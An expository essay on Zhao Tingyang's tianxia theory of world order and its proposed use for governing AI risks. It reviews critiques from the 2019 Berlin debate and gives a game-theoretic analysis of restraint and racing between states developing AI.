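# Tianxia world-order theory and the global governance of AI

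## What tianxia means and how it came to be applied to AI

Tianxia (天下), literally "all under heaven", is an old Chinese term for the world, or the part of it that Chinese rulers claimed. Since about 2000, a number of Chinese scholars have reworked it into a theory of world order. The best known, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, proposes a political system that would include every people on earth and stand above the nation-state. He also holds that only such a system could manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Critics call the proposal utopian, and some suspect it is a cover for Chinese power.

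### The word

The term appears on bronzes of the Zhou dynasty, which came to power around 1046 BCE, and in classics such as the *Book of Odes* and the *Analects* of Confucius. English-speaking scholars have never settled on one translation. The historian Peter Zarrow (2025), in a review of Zhao's *All under Heaven*, observes that they write "All-under-Heaven" for the literal sense and "kingdom" or "empire" for the practical one, which is China. Pines's *The tianxia 天下 concept and its conceptual evolution in China* traces how writers before the first empire of 221 BCE expanded or shrank the territory the term covered, often to suit the politics of the day. Under later emperors it sometimes meant only the provinces whose people the court's officials counted in the census, with "barbarians" living beyond. In an old text, tianxia may therefore mean the planet, the civilized world or one well-administered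 empire, and readers need context to tell which.

Zhao (2006), in *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia,天下)*, combines several senses of tianxia. The first is the earth, all the land under the sky. The second is *minxin*, "the people's hearts", the general acceptance that makes an order legitimate. The third is a world institution, a system of government for the whole. Zhao cites Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, for the view that a ruler enjoys all under heaven by governing its people to their satisfaction, and that land surrendered under duress does not count. A conqueror of the whole planet would therefore have tianxia only in the physical sense. Zhao calls today's world a "non-world" because it has no common institution and no general support for one.

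*Minxin* has the role in Zhao's theory that consent has in most Western ones. He would measure it by whether people freely choose to follow an authority, and he thinks sincere observation of social trends shows this better than elections distorted by money and media. By his account, the tradition tacitly assumes that most people do not know what is best for them but the elite do. He largely leaves open who would check the observers. He has since brought voting back into his thinking through "smart democracy", a scheme in which the public chooses what is desirable and expert committees decide what is feasible.

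Zhao traces the political sense of the word to a problem the Zhou faced some 3,000 years ago. They were a small tribe, fewer than 70,000 people by the estimate he uses, who with a few allies overthrew the Shang, a people of more than a million. They then led roughly a thousand tribes, some of them larger and potentially stronger than the Zhou, and could not control them by force. According to Zhao (2009), in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, they responded with a system that others had reasons to join, in which a common center arbitrated quarrels and sub-states ran their own economies and customs. The system ended in 221 BCE, when the ruler of Qin annexed the other states and founded a centralized empire. Zhao is not quite consistent about how fully the Zhou achieved tianxia. In 2006 he wrote that the empire of tianxia "has never really existed", but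 three years later he wrote that the Zhou had put the system into practice. These statements are compatible only if the Zhou order was a partial attempt, which is roughly how he treats it elsewhere.

Zarrow doubts that the concept can be separated from the state so easily. Classical writers did distinguish tianxia from *guo*, the state, and Zhao builds on the distinction. But in Zarrow's reading, some particular state always claimed to stand at the center of the world, and its claim defined what tianxia was. If Zarrow is right, the concept already implies a center, and Zhao has to show that it can be removed. Zhao believes he has done so. In the interview *Tianxia system for a future world and peace in the future* (2024), he says that his first book on the subject replaced the old hierarchy with a network that has no single center.

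### Zhao's books and the turn to AI

Zhao, born in 1961, is a professor at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state research academy in Beijing. He began writing on tianxia with an article in 2000, which grew into *The Tianxia System* (2005), a book he now describes as only an introduction. He set out the full theory in a 2016 Chinese book, which Joseph Harroff translated into English as *All under Heaven* (2021). The later book redefines politics as the art of turning hostility into hospitality. Zhao therefore sees war as the failure of politics, unlike the Prussian strategist Clausewitz, who saw it as the continuation of politics by other means. Zhao builds on this definition with three "constitutional concepts", under which a world system must leave nobody outside, reduce hostility before pursuing exclusive gain, and count a change as an improvement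 only if it makes things better for everyone.

AI came into this work late. Starting at the end of 2017, the Berggruen Institute, a think tank where Zhao is also a senior fellow, brought Chinese AI scientists together with philosophers versed in Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought. The resulting volume, described in the institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* announcement, came out in March 2020 with contributions from seventeen thinkers. Zhao called his chapter "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble".

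English-speaking AI researchers learned of Zhao through Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI. Ding devoted an issue of his newsletter to a long essay by Zhao on the near-term and long-term dangers of AI. *The Bostrom of China?* compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made superintelligence a respectable academic subject. The safety conditions Ding found in the essay included energy so plentiful that humans and machines need not compete for it, and a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. Zhao also called for a new kind of politics, an "all-under-heaven" system.

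The second chapter of his 2022 book on AI, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, again pairs a self-destruct device with world politics. Xuejian Zhou, reviewing the book, summarizes its reasoning that somebody must control the capital and power behind the technology, that only a tianxia system could do it, and that the system's global authority would serve to limit high-risk behavior of any kind. The second part of Routledge's English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027), is titled "The ChatGPT Era".

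Zhao argued that some problems are too large for states, and AI became one example, though he did not design the theory for it. In an interview with the sociologist Sari Hanafi, published as *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (Hanafi 2024), he said he hoped a new tianxia would solve technological risks, along with financial problems, climate change, pandemics and clashes of civilizations.

Zhao also says that nobody can build a world system until there are advances in AI, new energy sources such as controlled fusion, a single currency and a single world tax rate. If so, tianxia cannot protect anybody while companies and governments are developing that AI, and some weaker arrangement has to do so in the meantime. Zhao does not sound sure of any remedy. In a comment on a colleague's book about superintelligence, which Fudan University (2026) published in June, he warned, without exempting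 his own proposal, that all response strategies have shortcomings and may prove ineffective.

### States, borders and rival laboratories

International relations scholars use "sovereignty" to mean a state's exclusive authority over its own territory and people. They often call an order of sovereign states "Westphalian", after the European peace settlement of 1648. Because each state has the final say within its own borders, no government stands over all of them, and scholars call this absence "anarchy". Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, since states still trade with each other and sign treaties. They keep many of those treaties, but no one can reliably make a powerful state do so.

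Zhao gives a darker description of the present world, calling it a "Hobbesian chaos", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who thought that life without government would be a war of all against all. His newspaper-style essay *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* uses the phrase "chaos and anarchy" as if the two went together. The world is anarchic in the sense that it has no world government, but a scholar who has watched states cooperate for decades could reasonably reject the further claim that this produces chaos. In Zarrow's account of the book, Zhao would let states keep their national sovereignty and add a "world sovereignty" for questions that affect all of humanity.

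AI makes the case for something like tianxia easier to see. Suppose a company releases a model that helps criminals break into computer networks. The victims may live anywhere. Their governments cannot inspect the company or order it to stop, because it answers to another state, which collects the taxes but bears only a fraction of the damage. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. A government can tax or forbid such harm within its own country, but across borders it has to rely on persuasion, pressure and existing agreements, and a copied model can cross a border in minutes.

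Some uses of AI strain the order of states more than others. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi (2025), a political scientist at Peking University, sorts cross-border AI relations into four types according to how high the risk is and how easily the parties can identify it: regulation and prevention, coordinated development, race and confrontation, and cautious isolation. A rule that suits military AI may therefore be pointless for commercial services. Qi also notes that governments that perceive different levels of risk will differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. Any world institution would inherit this problem.

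Agreement about the danger does not remove the problem either. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) recalls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warning a Shanghai conference that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely. Dong sees a paradox behind this apparent consensus, since repeated conferences have identified shared risks.

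Part of the trouble is the AI race, in which states or companies cut back on safety or restraint for fear that a rival will get ahead. Two firms that compete for customers but still finish their safety tests are not racing in this sense. Even if each side would prefer that everyone go slowly, it may speed up because it cannot be sure the other will hold back. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that humankind should not build machines of very great intelligence unless someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. He concedes that the power such machines confer will tempt their builders to drop all restraint.

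Many participants expect the race to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across the board. Zhao's "super AI" is more capable than general AI and is also conscious of itself. On Xuejian Zhou's reading, Zhao locates the danger in this self-consciousness. A system that outperformed every human scientist and military commander but had no awareness of itself would not yet be super AI by Zhao's definition, though most AI researchers would call it a superintelligence and worry about it a great deal.

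### Three uses of one word

Much of the dispute over tianxia arises because people use the word for different things. Zhao uses it for a philosophical proposal. In a 2024 interview he said it is "not a political strategy" and certainly not a kind of diplomacy, which he said he has never studied. He also said the world does not yet have the conditions for it. When Hanafi asked how present-day China measures up, Zhao was not sure it could count as a model of tianxia, but he then called it an example of sorts, a "world-patterned" country that has housed many systems within one state since the Han dynasty.

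Other scholars have their own versions. Chu, in *Whither Chinese IR?*, describes several tianxia theories that draw on different texts and periods, though many of their proponents agree that a tianxia order would keep the peace better than the Westphalian one. The historian Xu Jilin opposes nationalism with his version. In *The New Tianxia*, he complains that the supremacy of the nation has become the dominant way of thinking among Chinese officials and ordinary people alike. The political scientist June Teufel Dreyer, whom Zarrow quotes, defines the tianxia system as a "Sino-centric hierarchical relationship among unequals". An argument against tianxia as Dreyer defines it may not apply to Xu's version. Zarrow thinks the charge of providing a fig leaf for Chinese expansion fits some of the wider discussion but clearly does not fit Zhao.

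The Chinese government's language, above all its slogan of a "community with a shared future", fits poorly with Zhao's own vocabulary. He says tianxia is a common system and not a community, because a community needs shared beliefs, while a system can include people who disagree. Officials can still borrow his ideas without his agreement. *All Under Heaven* (China Books Review, 2025) argues that the substance of tianxia matters less to the Chinese state than its usefulness in discrediting the American-led order. That is a claim about motive, and neither Zhao's disclaimers nor his post at a state academy can settle it.

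Readers can test by argument whether Zhao's ideas are consistent. For instance, if a change counts as an improvement only when everyone gains, one can ask how a world authority could ever shut down a dangerous laboratory whose owners would lose by it. Showing that any government would accept such an authority requires other evidence, and Zarrow complains that Zhao says virtually nothing about how to establish one.

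Zhao says that he is interested only in what tianxia could mean now, not in historical ideas about it, so an emperor's misdeeds do not refute him. But he has also written that the Zhou system created a peace that lasted for centuries, and historians can check that precedent. The evidence for or against a link to the Chinese state is what officials have written about AI, which institutions they have proposed, whom they have invited to join, and what limits they have accepted on their own laboratories. If Beijing's conduct turned out to be ordinary great-power politics, that would count heavily against the claim that China is putting tianxia into practice, but it would do little to weaken Zhao's argument for a world system.

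## The argument for a political order above the state

Zhao's argument for a world system starts with the question of what it means for a person to exist. He set it out in Berlin on 4 November 2019, when the philosophy department of the Free University met to discuss the German edition of his 2016 book. Ten scholars, most of them philosophers from German, Swiss, Austrian and Chinese universities, questioned him. *Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues) is an abridged record of the day in Chinese. Zhao checked the translation, and the record includes his replies but no further responses from the other scholars.

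### From existence to the world

Luise Müller, who teaches law in Dresden, asked whether Zhao could derive the conditions of fair coexistence from the logic of cooperation, or whether people would have to settle them by a democratic procedure. Zhao attempted the derivation, replying that all anyone can say about being as such is that being is being, which is a problem for nobody. Problems begin when humans learn to say "no". A creature that can say no can imagine alternatives and has to choose between them, so it faces the question of how to exist. Zhao adds that someone who is aware of existing also wants to go on existing. He considers this almost true by definition, and says "almost" only because people die.

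He then adds that nobody exists alone. Zhao (2012), in *The Ontology of Coexistence*, had already argued that "coexistence precedes existence" by separating things from deeds. A stone is what it is, whatever anyone thinks of it, but a friendship or a treaty exists only because somebody did something and other people responded. Zhao thinks that human life consists of deeds and that deeds always involve others, so he replaces Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I do, therefore I am".

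If people want to survive, and can do so only among others, their first concern should be to avoid destroying one another. Mutual safety therefore comes before private gain. Zhao thus defines politics as the art of turning hostility into hospitality, because an activity that leaves enemies as they were makes no one safer.

Zhao's last step extends the argument from persons to the whole world. In his 2009 article he holds that order inside a political body always requires order outside it, and he quotes Lü Buwei, a minister of the state of Qin in the third century BCE, who wrote that "no state can be safe if the world is in disorder". Trouble can reach any city or state from outside, but the world as a whole has no outside, so he concludes that it must be the largest political unit and the one that political thinkers consider first. Zhao complains that modern Western thought runs from the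 individual through the community to the nation-state and stops there. In his view the United Nations, which he calls an agora without a polis (a public forum without a political community), does not fill the gap because its members go there to bargain for their own interests.

### Hobbes, Schmitt and Morgenthau

Zhao presents his definition of politics as an alternative to those of several Western thinkers. Hobbes began with separate individuals who fear one another. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt held that a dispute over religion or trade becomes political once the parties group themselves as friends and enemies who might fight. Zhao thinks Schmitt's conclusion follows from Hobbes's individualism, and he credits Schmitt with describing Western political thinking honestly. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the "realist" school of international relations, saw politics between states as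 a struggle for power, a view Zhao also rejects. Zhao told Hanafi that politics is only a kind of war if it cannot at least reduce hostility.

This is a good question, but it does not refute Schmitt. He was describing what makes a conflict political, while Zhao is saying what politics ought to achieve. A doctor can define medicine as the art of curing people and still expect some patients to die. Similarly, Schmitt could have accepted Zhao's standard and predicted that states would keep failing to meet it.

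Schmitt argued that humanity as a whole cannot be a political unit because it has no enemy, at least on this planet. By his definition, an order with nobody outside it would not be political. Zhao can call the world the largest political unit only because he has dropped the enemy from his definition of politics.

Zhao is closer to Hobbes and Morgenthau than the contrasts he draws suggest. Hobbes also argued from the fear of death to the priority of safety, and from there to a common authority, but he did not extend the argument beyond the state. Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), conceded that permanent peace would require a world state, but thought nobody could create one under existing conditions. He would have disagreed with Zhao mainly about whether a political order above the state could be achieved.

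### Nobody outside

Treating the world as one unit leads to the principle of *wuwai*, "no outside". Zhao illustrates it with an old story about a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and did not look for it, since another man of Jing would find it. Confucius thought the man should have left out Jing and said that one man had lost a bow and another had found it, and Laozi, the sage of Daoism, would have left out "man" as well.

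In politics, the principle means that nobody is a foreigner, a pagan or an enemy by nature. People inside a tianxia order may still be rivals or dislike each other's religions, but no one may treat another group as essentially incompatible. Zhao contrasts this with the idea of a chosen people and the Christian category of the heathen, which he thinks left the West with a lasting fear of outsiders. The philosopher Xiang (2023), in *Tianxia and Its Decolonial Counterparts*, finds important similarities between Zhao's conception and the post-racial world imagined by decolonial thinkers of the global south.

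The first of Zhao's three constitutional concepts, the internalization of the world, turns this principle into an institution. The other two concepts need a group to apply to, and internalization includes everyone in that group. Relational rationality puts reducing hostility before increasing exclusive gain, and Confucian improvement requires that one party gain if and only if all the others do.

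Under internalization, all nations belong to one system, so none of them can push its burdens onto outsiders. In one interview, Zhao compares this to having everybody aboard Noah's Ark. In an exchange with Debray in *Tianxia*, published during the coronavirus pandemic, he used the disease as his example, since nobody is safe from a contagion until everybody is. In Berlin he added nuclear weapons, climate change, economic crises, AI and genetic engineering, none of which he thinks anyone can control locally. He wants to keep states and add a level above them only for problems of this size.

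Zhao does not want to force any state to join. In the Asian Review of Books, the reviewer of his short English book, *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*, lists what he thinks held the Zhou system together: joining benefited states more than staying out, the states depended on one another to their mutual benefit, and common enterprises were good for all of them. As a modern comparison, the reviewer notes that no one today talks about Sussex going to war with Kent, because the people of both counties have long thought of themselves as English.

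Including everyone in one political order does not by itself remove externalities, though Zhao writes as though it did. Economists use "internalizing" an externality to mean making whoever causes the harm bear its cost. A factory can poison a river for a century even though it and the village downstream belong to the same country. Common membership gives the villagers a legislature to petition and a court to sue in, but somebody still has to pass the law and enforce it. Similarly, a tianxia system would make an AI developer's harm to people abroad a domestic matter. That would be a real gain, because some authority would finally have jurisdiction, but the harm would continue until that authority acted.

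Zhao also leaves unclear who the members of his order would be. He speaks of including all nations and all peoples. Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher from Dortmund, pointed out in Berlin that more than two-thirds of the 200 largest economic entities are companies. He said that companies pursue their own interest more single-mindedly than any state, and that he could find no place for them in Zhao's order. Zhao called this the most interesting of Neuhäuser's questions and admitted that he had not studied companies. This is a serious gap in a theory that people now apply to AI, which companies largely build.

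### Compossibility and the Golden Rule

A system that includes everyone has to accommodate people who disagree about nearly everything. Zhao used to call the relation between them "harmony", the usual English translation of the Chinese word *he* (和). In 2009 he explained that harmony needs difference and is the opposite of sameness, citing a minister's remark to a duke that nobody could bear to eat soup made by adding water to water.

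By the time of the Berlin debate, Zhao had come to think the translation misleading. In early political texts, he says, the word *he* means that peoples or states are compatible, and he now prefers Leibniz's term "compossibility". Leibniz noticed that things possible separately may be impossible together. For example, if two religions each require being a city's only public faith, either could exist there, but not both. Two religions that tolerate each other are compossible. Leibniz's God creates the richest collection of things that can exist together, and Zhao wants a political order modeled on this.

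Zhao replaced "harmony" with "compossibility" because "harmony" sounds like a value that belongs to one culture, while "compossibility" describes a state of affairs. Robin Celikates, a philosopher at the Free University, had asked who would decide what harmony requires, and whether deciding this was not itself a political act. If "compossibility" means only the ability to exist together, Zhao can answer that nobody's values are built into it.

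But compossibility is also a weaker condition than harmony. Zhao defined harmony in 2009 as a relation in which each party does well only if the other does, whereas compossible things need only be able to exist in the same world. Two nuclear powers that deter each other for fifty years are compossible, though they may be as hostile at the end as at the beginning. Zhao therefore needs Confucian improvement to restore the mutual benefit that compossibility leaves out, but a requirement that everyone gain is no longer a neutral description of what can exist.

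Zhao thinks the world can do without a common faith but needs one ethical rule. The traditional Confucian form of the Golden Rule is not to do to others what we would not want done to ourselves. According to Hanafi, Zhao objects that this makes "I" the sole judge of what is good. Someone who would welcome missionaries, for example, will see no harm in sending them to his neighbors. Zhao's version is "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them." It lets each person decide what counts as mistreatment of himself, which Zhao says makes the rule reciprocal and truly universal.

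Taken literally, the revised rule gives everybody a veto. A burglar would not like the police to arrest him, and the owner of a dangerous laboratory would not like inspectors to close it. Zhao answers the burglar's case with another part of his philosophy. He told the Berlin meeting that people receive all their human rights at birth as a kind of advance, and that anyone who violates another person's right forfeits the corresponding right of his own. The laboratory is a harder case because its owner may not have harmed anyone yet. A world authority over risky technology would mostly have to act before the damage, and neither the revised rule nor the forfeiture of rights is a basis for deciding when it may do so.

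### What is and what ought to be

Ralph Weber of the University of Basel thought that Zhao had blurred the line between what is and what ought to be. Tianxia can mean the world, which already exists, or an order with nobody outside it, which does not yet exist. The Zhou supposedly had an imperfect version of such an order, so the ideal goes beyond its only example. Weber found this in-between status attractive, and also convenient, because it lets Zhao shift between fact and ideal as the argument requires. Zhao can cite the Zhou to critics who call the ideal unworkable. If historians object that the Zhou order was a hierarchy, he can reply that tianxia is an ideal. Weber also sensed a suggestion, never stated outright, that present-day China ought to become the new center.

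Zhao replied that he admires the philosopher David Hume's argument that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is". He accepts it for science and for knowledge generally, but not for things that people make. For God, he argued, "ought" and "is" are the same, because whatever God wills becomes real. Humans have a little of this power, since they create institutions and history. A constitution, for example, exists because some people thought it ought to. Zhao granted that people cannot simply wish an order into being, but said they can choose among the "oughts" that really are possible.

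Zhao is right that people create institutions according to their values, but this does not answer Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is". People also created slavery according to their values, and that does not tell us whether slavery was justified. Zhao's qualification that the options must be "really possible" also brings back the distinction he wanted to dissolve, since someone now has to examine the world to find out whether a tianxia order is possible.

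Zhao's answer to the next Chinese speaker, the Fudan University philosopher Sun Xiangchen, supports Weber's point. Sun called tianxia an ideal that nobody had ever realized. Zhao answered that what the Zhou were actually like is not so important for the theory, but then argued that their political model had lasted 800 years. If the actual Zhou matter so little to the theory, their 800 years can't be strong evidence for it. Zhao's best statement on the matter was that the Zhou created the concept and he invented the theory. If so, the theory has no track record, good or bad.

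### The circle around *minxin*

Walter Pfannkuche, who heads the philosophy department at Kassel, objected to Zhao's account of legitimacy. He reconstructed it in three stages:

1. A system of rules is legitimate if everyone agrees to it. Since that never happens, Zhao needs a weaker test.
2. A system is legitimate if most people agree to it. But majorities do not reliably choose what is best for the public or even for themselves.
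3. A system is therefore legitimate only if it expresses *minxin*, the people's hearts.

Pfannkuche took *minxin* to mean laws or principles that are good for everyone and that everyone would therefore accept. But this again requires unanimous agreement, which Zhao had rejected as impossible. Pfannkuche concluded that we must usually settle for rules with majority support, reached through public deliberation in which everyone has a reason to take part. He worried about permanent minorities, especially in a world state, where a group that loses every vote has nowhere else to go. He thought such a state should let people move freely and let regions keep different laws.

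Zhao conceded that his argument is circular. He said he used to be afraid of circular arguments but has come to suspect that no philosophical theory avoids them and that they need not be mistakes. In his view, reality does not consist of logic. He said that even the mathematician David Hilbert explained the basic concepts of his geometry in terms of one another.

The comparison with Hilbert does not help Pfannkuche much. Hilbert defined "point" and "line" only through the axioms that connect them, but mathematicians can still prove theorems from those axioms and check that the axioms are consistent. Pfannkuche's difficulty is different, because when the supporters of two rival world orders each say that the people's hearts are with them, he has no way to tell which claim is true.

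Zhao also had a better reply, which he did not fully develop. He said that what the people's hearts favor differs from what people want, just as a teacher may offer knowledge that students would rather not have. If *minxin* concerns needs, an order could have it without unanimous consent, and the argument would no longer be circular. The serious difficulty is that somebody must then determine what people need, even against what they say they want, which again raises Celikates's question about who decides. Zhao would give part of this job to his expert committees, but their authority would also have to be legitimate. He would also have to explain why his Golden Rule lets people judge for themselves what they dislike, while his account of legitimacy lets others judge what they need.

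### How far the steps carry

Even if no one can exist without others, as Zhao argues, it does not follow that everyone depends on everyone else, still less that all people need a single political system. People need others to raise them and talk to them, but those others can all belong to one society. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia lived for thousands of years without knowing of each other. To justify a worldwide political order, Zhao needs the further premise that people anywhere can now do serious harm to people everywhere. Nuclear weapons and pandemics make that premise plausible, but it is a claim about present-day technology and trade and cannot be derived from an analysis of existence.

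The step from safety to *mutual* safety has a similar gap. Stefan Gosepath of the Free University observed that someone strong enough to dominate the others for a long time can be quite safe and may find it rational to keep dominating them. Zhao agreed that the danger is real. He said that morality exists only where everybody is weak, and that humanity is lucky that everybody is. His argument therefore holds only as long as no party becomes strong enough to stop fearing the rest.

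Lü Buwei's maxim is too strong as well. Switzerland, which Zhao likes to cite as a miniature tianxia because its language groups share one commonwealth with a weak center, stayed out of both world wars while its neighbors fought. Hobbes relied on similar facts in *Leviathan* (1651), where he describes kings who face each other like gladiators but whose subjects escape the misery of lawless individuals, because each king protects the industry of his own people. If well-run states remain habitable in a disordered world, they have no overwhelming reason to accept a superior. To answer Hobbes, Zhao has to point to particular dangers that no state can keep out.

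Even where states need order among themselves, treaties and deterrence might provide enough of it. Régis Debray, the French philosopher who debated tianxia with Zhao, doubts that a looser arrangement could turn into a real union without a power to impose it. He asked which court would guarantee the world constitution and in what language it would be written. In the essay Debray was responding to, Zhao had answered the fear of a Chinese-run peace by writing that under tianxia "the system itself is king", which describes the finished order but leaves open who would set it up.

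The steps from coexistence to a world system do not follow by logic alone. With the added premises about shared danger and shared weakness, they make a reasonable case that states need some common authority over a few problems. This is less than tianxia but more than states have now.

Zhao has made it fairly easy to conceive of a political order that has no enemy and does not require its members to share beliefs, though he has not reconciled his accounts of consent and need. An argument like his can show that such an order is coherent, but not that anyone could build it or keep it running. Critics at two Berggruen Institute conferences made much the same point when they said that Zhao had produced a purely rational theory with no vision for putting it into practice. He does not dispute this. He told Müller that his derivation fixed only a theoretical starting point, and that if he were a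 politician responsible for building a good society, he would probably worry himself to death.

Zhao insists that tianxia is no utopia, and has coined the word "contopia" for a shared world that people could actually reach. In 2012, criticizing the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for assuming ideal conditions of debate, he wrote that an imagined world may be of no practical use if nobody can get there from the real one. By that standard, he still needs to explain how the world could get from its present order to tianxia.

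## Relational rationality and Confucian improvement in an AI race

Zhao's first constitutional concept determines who belongs to a tianxia order. The other two, relational rationality and Confucian improvement, concern how members treat each other, and they are the closest he comes to explaining how rivals could stop harming one another. He describes both in the terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, so readers can check whether the two principles would help states racing to build powerful AI.

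### The two principles

Zhao uses "individual rationality" to mean choosing whatever best serves one's own interest. Relational rationality puts reducing mutual hostility ahead of exclusive gain. In the Berlin debate, which Zhao and colleagues published, he told Gosepath that he does not want one to replace the other. People need collective reason to make decisions as a community and relational reason to settle conflicts. They also need individual reason, though it cannot solve life's problems alone.

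"Ahead of" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a state considers only the options that leave the least hostility, then chooses the most profitable of them. Such a state might keep restraining itself while a rival overtook it. On the loose reading, hostility counts against an option, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. Zhao's word "priority" suggests the strict reading, but the loose one is easier to defend and quantify.

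Confucian improvement takes its name from a saying of Confucius, which Zhao renders as: one becomes established if and only if one lets others be established. He contrasts it with the usual test in economics. Suppose a change takes each party i's payoff from u_i to v_i.

- The change is a Pareto improvement if v_i ≥ u_i for every party and v_i > u_i for at least one.
- The change is a Confucian improvement if v_i > u_i for every party.

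Economists already had the second idea, which they call a strict Pareto improvement. Zhao's contribution is the proposal to make it a constitutional rule.

Harmony, as Zhao defined it in 2009, is a much stronger requirement than Confucian improvement. The two players' fortunes must rise and fall together, and promoting the other's success must be each one's "dominating strategy". This condition applies to the whole relationship, not just a single change. If it held, the players would rank all possible outcomes in the same order and would have no reason to race. Rival states are not in that position, so Confucian improvement is more useful for asking how they might get out of a race.

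### The imitation test

Zhao argues against hostility with a thought experiment that he calls the imitation test. The players begin in a Hobbesian state of nature, and each pursues only his own interest. They watch each other and copy whatever works, so no strategy gives anyone an advantage for long. The game stabilizes when all the players have learned all the successful strategies and are, in Zhao's words, "equally smart or equally stupid".

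Zhao then asks what happens to a strategy once everybody uses it. If a state gains by stealing its rivals' research, the rivals will learn to steal too, and all of them will end up with higher costs and fewer secrets. He calls a strategy irrational if it defeats itself in this way. He argues that only a strategy that puts coexistence first keeps working when others copy it, because it provokes no retaliation.

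Zhao expects something similar in the world economy. Zarrow quotes a passage from *All under Heaven* in which Zhao predicts that knowledge that is now monopolized will become common, so that exploiting states gradually lose their advantages and zero-sum competition becomes "increasingly pointless".

Zhao calls the surviving strategy evolutionarily stable, but his test is weaker than the one biologists use. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when everybody follows it, a newcomer who does something else cannot do better. Zhao tests only how a strategy fares against copies of itself. Honest people who leave their doors unlocked pass his test, because they live well together. Their strategy is not evolutionarily stable, because a burglar who moved in could do better than they do. He would fail only if the residents could retaliate, so Zhao's argument depends heavily on retaliation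 and on having time to carry it out.

Pfannkuche wondered why self-interested players would need another kind of rationality. If the game becomes stable once everyone has run out of new strategies, they can reach stability without trusting each other.

### Two states in a race

The following example is not Zhao's own. Each of two states can restrain its AI development or race. The numbers show how good each result is for each state, all things considered, with the first state's number first.

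| | Second state restrains | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First state races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both states race, they get 2 each. Moving from there to mutual restraint gives them 4 each, which is a Confucian improvement. A deal that gave them 5 and 2 would be only a Pareto improvement, because the second state would gain nothing. The concept of Confucian improvement identifies mutual restraint as the better outcome, but it gives neither state a motive to keep to it, because each gets one point more by racing whatever the other does. A state that races gets 5 instead of 4 if the other shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

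The imitation test helps if the states face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that races first gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 4 every time. If w is the chance of another round, restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 3w, or w ≥ 1/3. AI is a hard case because the winner of the race might be able to prevent another round, leaving the loser unable to retaliate.

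Suppose both states now adopt relational rationality in its loose form, and each dislikes exploiting a restrained rival enough that its payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 3. Each state then does better to restrain itself if the other does (4 against 3), but still does better to race if the other races (2 against 1). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can each catch a hare alone but need one another to catch a deer. Müller used the same story in Berlin to explain the kind of cooperation Zhao wants.

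In an assurance game, a state's best choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is best when p is at least 1/2. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, p must be at least 4/5. The general threshold is b/(a + b), where a is what a state loses by racing against a restrainer instead of joining it, and b is what it loses by being the only one to restrain. Better motives lower the threshold by increasing a, but they cannot bring it to zero while b is positive. Two states with excellent intentions will therefore still race if each doubts the other enough, which makes verification as important as motive.

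The motives also have to change on both sides. If only one state's motives change, the other will race regardless, and the first will then do better by racing too.

Zhao writes that aversion to risk is much stronger under relational rationality than under individual rationality. In this game, that aversion could undermine his argument. A state that judges each option by its worst result will race, because the lowest payoff is 2 for racing and 1 for restraint. Zhao presumably means the risk of mutual ruin, but a cautious government may think first of the risk to itself.

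### Inspection and fear

Inspections can also turn the dilemma into an assurance game, even if the states' motives stay selfish. In this example, the original payoffs apply, but inspections give each state an even chance of catching a secret racer early enough to start racing too, in which case both get 2. Racing against a restrainer is then worth 3.5 on average, and restraining alone is worth 1.5. Restraint is best if p is at least 1/2, the same threshold as with relational rationality. With both inspections and relational rationality, the threshold falls to 1/4.

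Fear of a shared disaster has a similar effect. Suppose each state expects a loss of L if either or both of them race. If L is greater than 1, restraint is best when p is at least 1/L. This threshold is 1/2 again when L is 2, and 1/10 when L is 10. But a state that is certain its rival will race cannot prevent the disaster by holding back, and it still gets more from racing (2 − L) than from restraint (1 − L). Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large L becomes. Restraint is the best reply to a racer only if a second racer would add more than 1 to the expected loss.

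These results strengthen Pfannkuche's main objection. He cited the philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Gauthier, who held that a rational person should practice "constrained maximization". A constrained maximizer follows basic rules because others would otherwise distrust him and refuse to cooperate with him. If following these rules benefits the individual, a society could organize itself on individual rationality alone. Pfannkuche asked what relational rationality could do that individual rationality could not.

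Zhao replied with deliberately odd sums. He said individual rationality can produce three results: 1 + 1 = 2, a fair division that almost never happens; 1 − 1 = 0, mutual destruction; and 2 + 0 = 2, in which the winner takes nearly everything. Relational rationality aims at 1 + 1 = 3, because people who fully trust each other hardly need to guard their interests and can help each other to new opportunities. His example was Chinese villagers, who built each other's houses and brought in each other's harvests without keeping accounts. He says this custom has faded since the 1990s.

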